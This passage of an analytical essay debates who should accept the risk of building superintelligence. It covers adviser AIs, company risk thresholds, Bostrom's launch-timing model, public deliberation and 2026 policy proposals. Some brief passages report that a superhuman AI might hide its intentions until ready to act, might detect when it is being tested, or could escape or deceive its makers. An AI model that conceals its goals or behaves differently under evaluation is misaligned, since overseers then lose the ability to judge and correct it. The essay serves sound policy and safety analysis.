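Citizens also need to see the evidence about an AI's dangers and safety to judge whether they should take power back from it. When a reader proposed restricting what AI researchers may publish, an author from the AI Futures Project replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to assess the dangers of AI and the arguments that particular systems are safe.

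Another reader thought the plan paid too little attention to politics. They argued that a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would probably take over the AI companies. A takeover could make regulation easier, but it would also give one government control of the most powerful AIs, which would make it hard to spread power widely.

The plan's prosperity could make it harder to reverse. If taking power back meant returning to the old economy, someone whose wealth had risen 200-fold would lose 99.5 per cent of it, and few electorates would vote for that, even after a serious warning about the AIs. Voters would be freer to act if they could take back one power at a time, such as the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the automated factories kept running. Engineers can make this possible by keeping the weapons and factory systems separate from the start, but separating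 them will be much harder once both depend on the same AI.

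## Who accepts the risk of building a superintelligence in the first place

Every way of dividing power between people and a superintelligence assumes that somebody has already built one. Building one risks catastrophe, because its goals might lead it to kill everyone or take power permanently. The superintelligence cannot judge beforehand whether that risk is acceptable, since it does not exist yet. If all goes well, it could calculate afterwards that the risk had been 1 in 10, but a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to ask it. People, or some weaker machine, must therefore decide whether to take this risk, even if a superintelligence is to settle every other question about acceptable risk.

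### Advice from weaker AI systems

Each generation of AI could judge whether the next was safe to build, starting with a system too weak to do serious harm. But people would still have to build the first system and set the risk limit that later ones apply. That limit would have to cover the combined risk of all the generations, since ten generations with a 1 per cent risk each add up to a risk of nearly 10 per cent.

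Weaker AI systems could still be useful advisers. If a planned superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and an adviser catches 90 per cent of such flaws with no false alarms, the risk falls to 2.4 per cent when the adviser finds nothing. But if the same company trained both systems in the same way, the adviser might share half of the possible flaws and be unable to detect them. Even if it still caught 90 per cent of the rest, finding nothing would lower the risk only to about 12 per cent. Advisers with different training would help, but nobody could measure how many flaws they miss in a superintelligence until one existed.

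Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, gives a reason to expect the worse case. Engineers usually learn from failures and try again, but a superhuman AI might hide its intentions until it was ready to act, leaving them no second chance. He adds that the latest AIs usually detect when someone is testing them.

Even a perfect adviser would only provide the probability of losing everything. Someone would still have to decide whether a 2.4 per cent risk was acceptable.

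### The limits that companies set

AI companies currently decide largely for themselves whether to accept the risk of building a superintelligence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which a severe risk from their models would become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union announced at the same summit that they intended to define such thresholds too, and hoped to do so before the next summit, in France.

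Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. For example, a company might decide to strengthen the safeguards on a model that can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, or not to release the model. In aviation, by contrast, a government regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and states it as a probability.

What a model can do is an imperfect substitute for how likely it is to cause harm. Suppose that a model raises the success rate of attempted biological attacks from 1 to 2 per cent. If ten groups a year make an attempt, the model causes one extra successful attack per decade on average. If 100 groups do, it causes one every year. The risk is ten times higher, although the model's capability is the same. Companies have a fair excuse for measuring capabilities instead of risk, because they can test what a model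 does much more easily than they can count would-be attackers. But as a result, the public never learns what chance of disaster a company has accepted on its behalf.

Many companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the baseline rises with each release, so increases that everybody regards as small can compound. If each new model adds 10 per cent to the risk from the last, the risk more than doubles after eight models.

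Release may also be too late to apply a limit, because a superintelligence that could escape or deceive its makers would be dangerous from the time they first ran it. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about decisions about internal use than about public releases.

### Proposals for outside limits

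Many experts think that limits set by a third party would reduce the risks from AI. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Under one measure, a third party would set clear limits on risk or capability, and development or deployment would stop immediately if a model crossed them. Between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, and 97 per cent thought it technically feasible. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had wider support, at 70 to 91 per cent.

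The survey is less direct evidence for third-party limits than its figures make it seem. It covered four types of risk, namely disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but not the loss of control over a superintelligence. The experts judged each measure on the assumption that the law required it and competent regulators oversaw it, though much of the doubt is about whether those conditions would hold. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry. They also judged whether outside limits would work, not who has the right to set them.

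Raman and colleagues want developers, governments, researchers and civil society to agree on thresholds together. They recommend a margin of safety to allow for errors in the estimates, and they would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than wait for better data. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to consult the public, for example through panels that represent the affected groups.

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk to accept, which belongs to democratic institutions. They point to the example of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr believed that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept.

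Starr did not strictly follow this rule, since he also recommended limits for nuclear power. But a regulator can reject an engineer's recommendation, whereas a company that sets its own threshold doesn't need anyone's agreement. Khlaaf and West regard existential risk from AI as speculative and think talk of it helps companies justify rushing. People who take the risk seriously have an even stronger reason to want someone other than the companies to set the limit, because they think the companies are risking everyone's lives.

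### Bostrom's timing model

A threshold for danger leaves out what people might gain by taking the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the danger against the gain, counting only people who are already alive. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

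His simplest version has two options, launching a superintelligence now or never. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. A cautious attitude to risk makes less difference than one might expect. Someone who squares probabilities, like the second adviser in case 1, would still launch at any risk below 83 per cent if they valued every year of life equally.

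The figure of 97 per cent depends on leaving out the option of launching later, when more research has made the system safer. Bostrom's next version includes it. People die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year (1 in 40) until the launch, and research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

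(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which research shrinks the risk.

If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19 per cent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss are nearly equal. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at 8.1 months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

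In a more elaborate version of Bostrom's analysis, safety research speeds up once a system is ready, because researchers can study the system itself. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What the model leaves out

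The model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population, rather than the model's 2.5 per cent. The average person does have roughly 40 years left, but most people alive today will die decades from now. Using the actual death rate in the same formula lowers the acceptable risk by a large factor.

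| Yearly cut in the risk from research | Launch when the risk reaches (2.5% die each year) | Launch when the risk reaches (0.8% die each year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, a risk that starts at 20 per cent takes roughly ten years, instead of eight months, to fall to an acceptable level. The death rate would rise slowly as today's population aged, but not enough to bring the wait back down to eight months.

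People of different ages should also want different launch dates if they consider only their own survival. An 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year should be willing to launch at a risk of about 32 per cent, assuming the same rate of research. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate the superintelligence would provide, so they should wait while they are young and the risk is still falling. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and argues that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, so a society that prioritizes the worst off should move faster.

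The answer changes far more if future generations count. Giving 8 billion people an extra 1,360 years each would add about 10¹³ years of life. Pettigrew's long happy future contained 10¹⁹. If that future were otherwise assured, raising the chance of extinction by about one in a million would cancel the whole gain. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best by this standard if they make extinction less likely, and his new paper deliberately sets the standard aside. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

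Somebody also has to choose a discount rate. If people value each future year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. Economists often use such rates, but evidence about AI cannot show how much a person should care about the year 2500.

The model also leaves out any other way for people to live longer. Bostrom accepts that ordinary medicine could change the result. If doctors could expect to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a superintelligence. He considers such a sudden improvement unlikely, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Less powerful AI might shorten that process, though, and the more it did, the weaker the case for haste would be.

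Even if we accept the model's assumptions, a higher life expectancy may not make a risk acceptable. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe can also be read as the share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore score the same as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would approve the first launch. A defender could answer that it is especially unfair because the survivors profit from the deaths of others, but the second launch would probably leave no survivors, which most people would consider even worse.

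The comparison with surgery leaves out who decides. Each heart patient can consult a surgeon, weigh the danger, and accept or refuse the operation. Building a superintelligence would expose all 8 billion people to the risk, including many who would refuse it. Bostrom's numbers could help people think about their own interests, but they cannot replace consent. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That is harsh, since the paper also recommends a pause, but a reader could easily take the 97 per cent figure as permission to proceed.

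### The case for asking everyone

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, want the public to choose which catastrophic risks to run. They criticise the study of existential risk for building a small group's values into its basic definitions. Under Bostrom's early definition, for example, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. People who accept that definition see a halt to technological progress as a danger, but others may see acceleration as the danger.

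This criticism applies less to Bostrom's new paper, which counts only living people, whose survival almost everyone values. But the paper assumes that people would risk their remaining years for a chance at a much longer life, and many might not. In the American poll on AI rule, 58 per cent of respondents said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

Cremer and Kemp argue that a decision about everyone's future belongs to everyone. They also expect a large and varied public to judge better than a few experts, citing a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group can solve a problem better than a group of the best individual solvers. However, everyone in that model shares the same goal. The model therefore supports consulting widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but it does not help people who disagree about how large a chance of one to accept.

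Cremer and Kemp also argue that democracy is a safeguard, since voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill a large share of them. They cite surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons. In the Iran experiment, however, most Americans approved a nuclear strike, but its victims would have been foreigners. A failed superintelligence would kill the voters too, so the argument from self-interest is stronger for superintelligence than for a nuclear strike.

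Cremer and Kemp suggest surveys and assemblies in which citizens hear evidence and deliberate. They also want ordinary citizens to approve policies that experts propose for reducing catastrophic risks.

### The case against it

Public deliberation could be worthwhile even if it is slow. If a citizens' assembly delayed a superintelligence by six months, about 31 million people, or 0.4 per cent of humanity, would die in that time. Even if the superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Deciding whether to build a superintelligence takes years, so an assembly could meet while companies were still developing the system and might cause no delay at all.

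Competition is a bigger obstacle to consulting the public than the time it takes. If one country stops to consult its citizens, development may continue in a less careful country, or in a secret military programme at home. Bostrom lists these among the ways a pause could backfire. He also fears that better chips and algorithms could accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump when it ended, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead for extra safety work, because this requires no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But the company would then decide how much risk everyone else bears. Bostrom also notes that the leaders are currently only a few months ahead.

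Critics of public involvement also say that ordinary people misjudge technical risks. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge the common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The public could also be too cautious about AI, or not cautious enough, since someone who knows AI only as a useful assistant may find it hard to imagine losing control of it.

Experts know more than the public about how AI systems work, and a public vote on whether a particular training method is safe would make little sense. Their advantage is smaller when they forecast something that has never happened, as the wide disagreement at the Carnegie Endowment's workshops on nuclear crises suggests. Experts also have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept. Their expertise is therefore a good reason to let them estimate the danger, but a poor reason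 to let them set the limit on acceptable risk, particularly when many of them work for companies that profit from going ahead.

### Rival claims in 2026

By the end of 2026, the main proposals differed widely on who should decide whether to accept the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so companies would still decide whether to build stronger models, subject to a government veto.

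On 12 November, several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings. A judge could rule without waiting for a new law, but would have to apply an existing one to a danger that falls mostly on people outside California.

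The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" relies on an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, a ten-year wait if it could otherwise arrive in 2030. Bostrom's timing model supports a delay of nearly the same length if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. With the actual death rate, a starting risk of about 20 per cent is enough to justify that delay. The length of the delay is therefore easier to defend than letting these two countries decide, since they contain only about a fifth of the world's people.

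Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to halt the growth of AI capabilities before anyone builds a superintelligence. The treaty would put the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, states could destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, but he rejects violence by individuals as wrong and useless. He thinks customers can decide for themselves whether to use a product that endangers only them, but that treaties should govern one that could kill people on the other side of the planet. In 2000, he had wanted the engineer to make a one-time engineering decision of this kind.

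On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could give a voice to countries that have no leading AI companies. But the countries closest to building a superintelligence could refuse to join, which is the difficulty that defeated the Baruch Plan.

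American voters have so far expressed a view only through polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published by the polling centre AP-NORC in October, reports that 64 per cent of adults hold that opinion, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent think development is too slow. This suggests that most adults want development to slow down, though perhaps because they fear for their jobs rather than their lives. The poll doesn't show how small the risk would have to be before they agreed to building a superintelligence.
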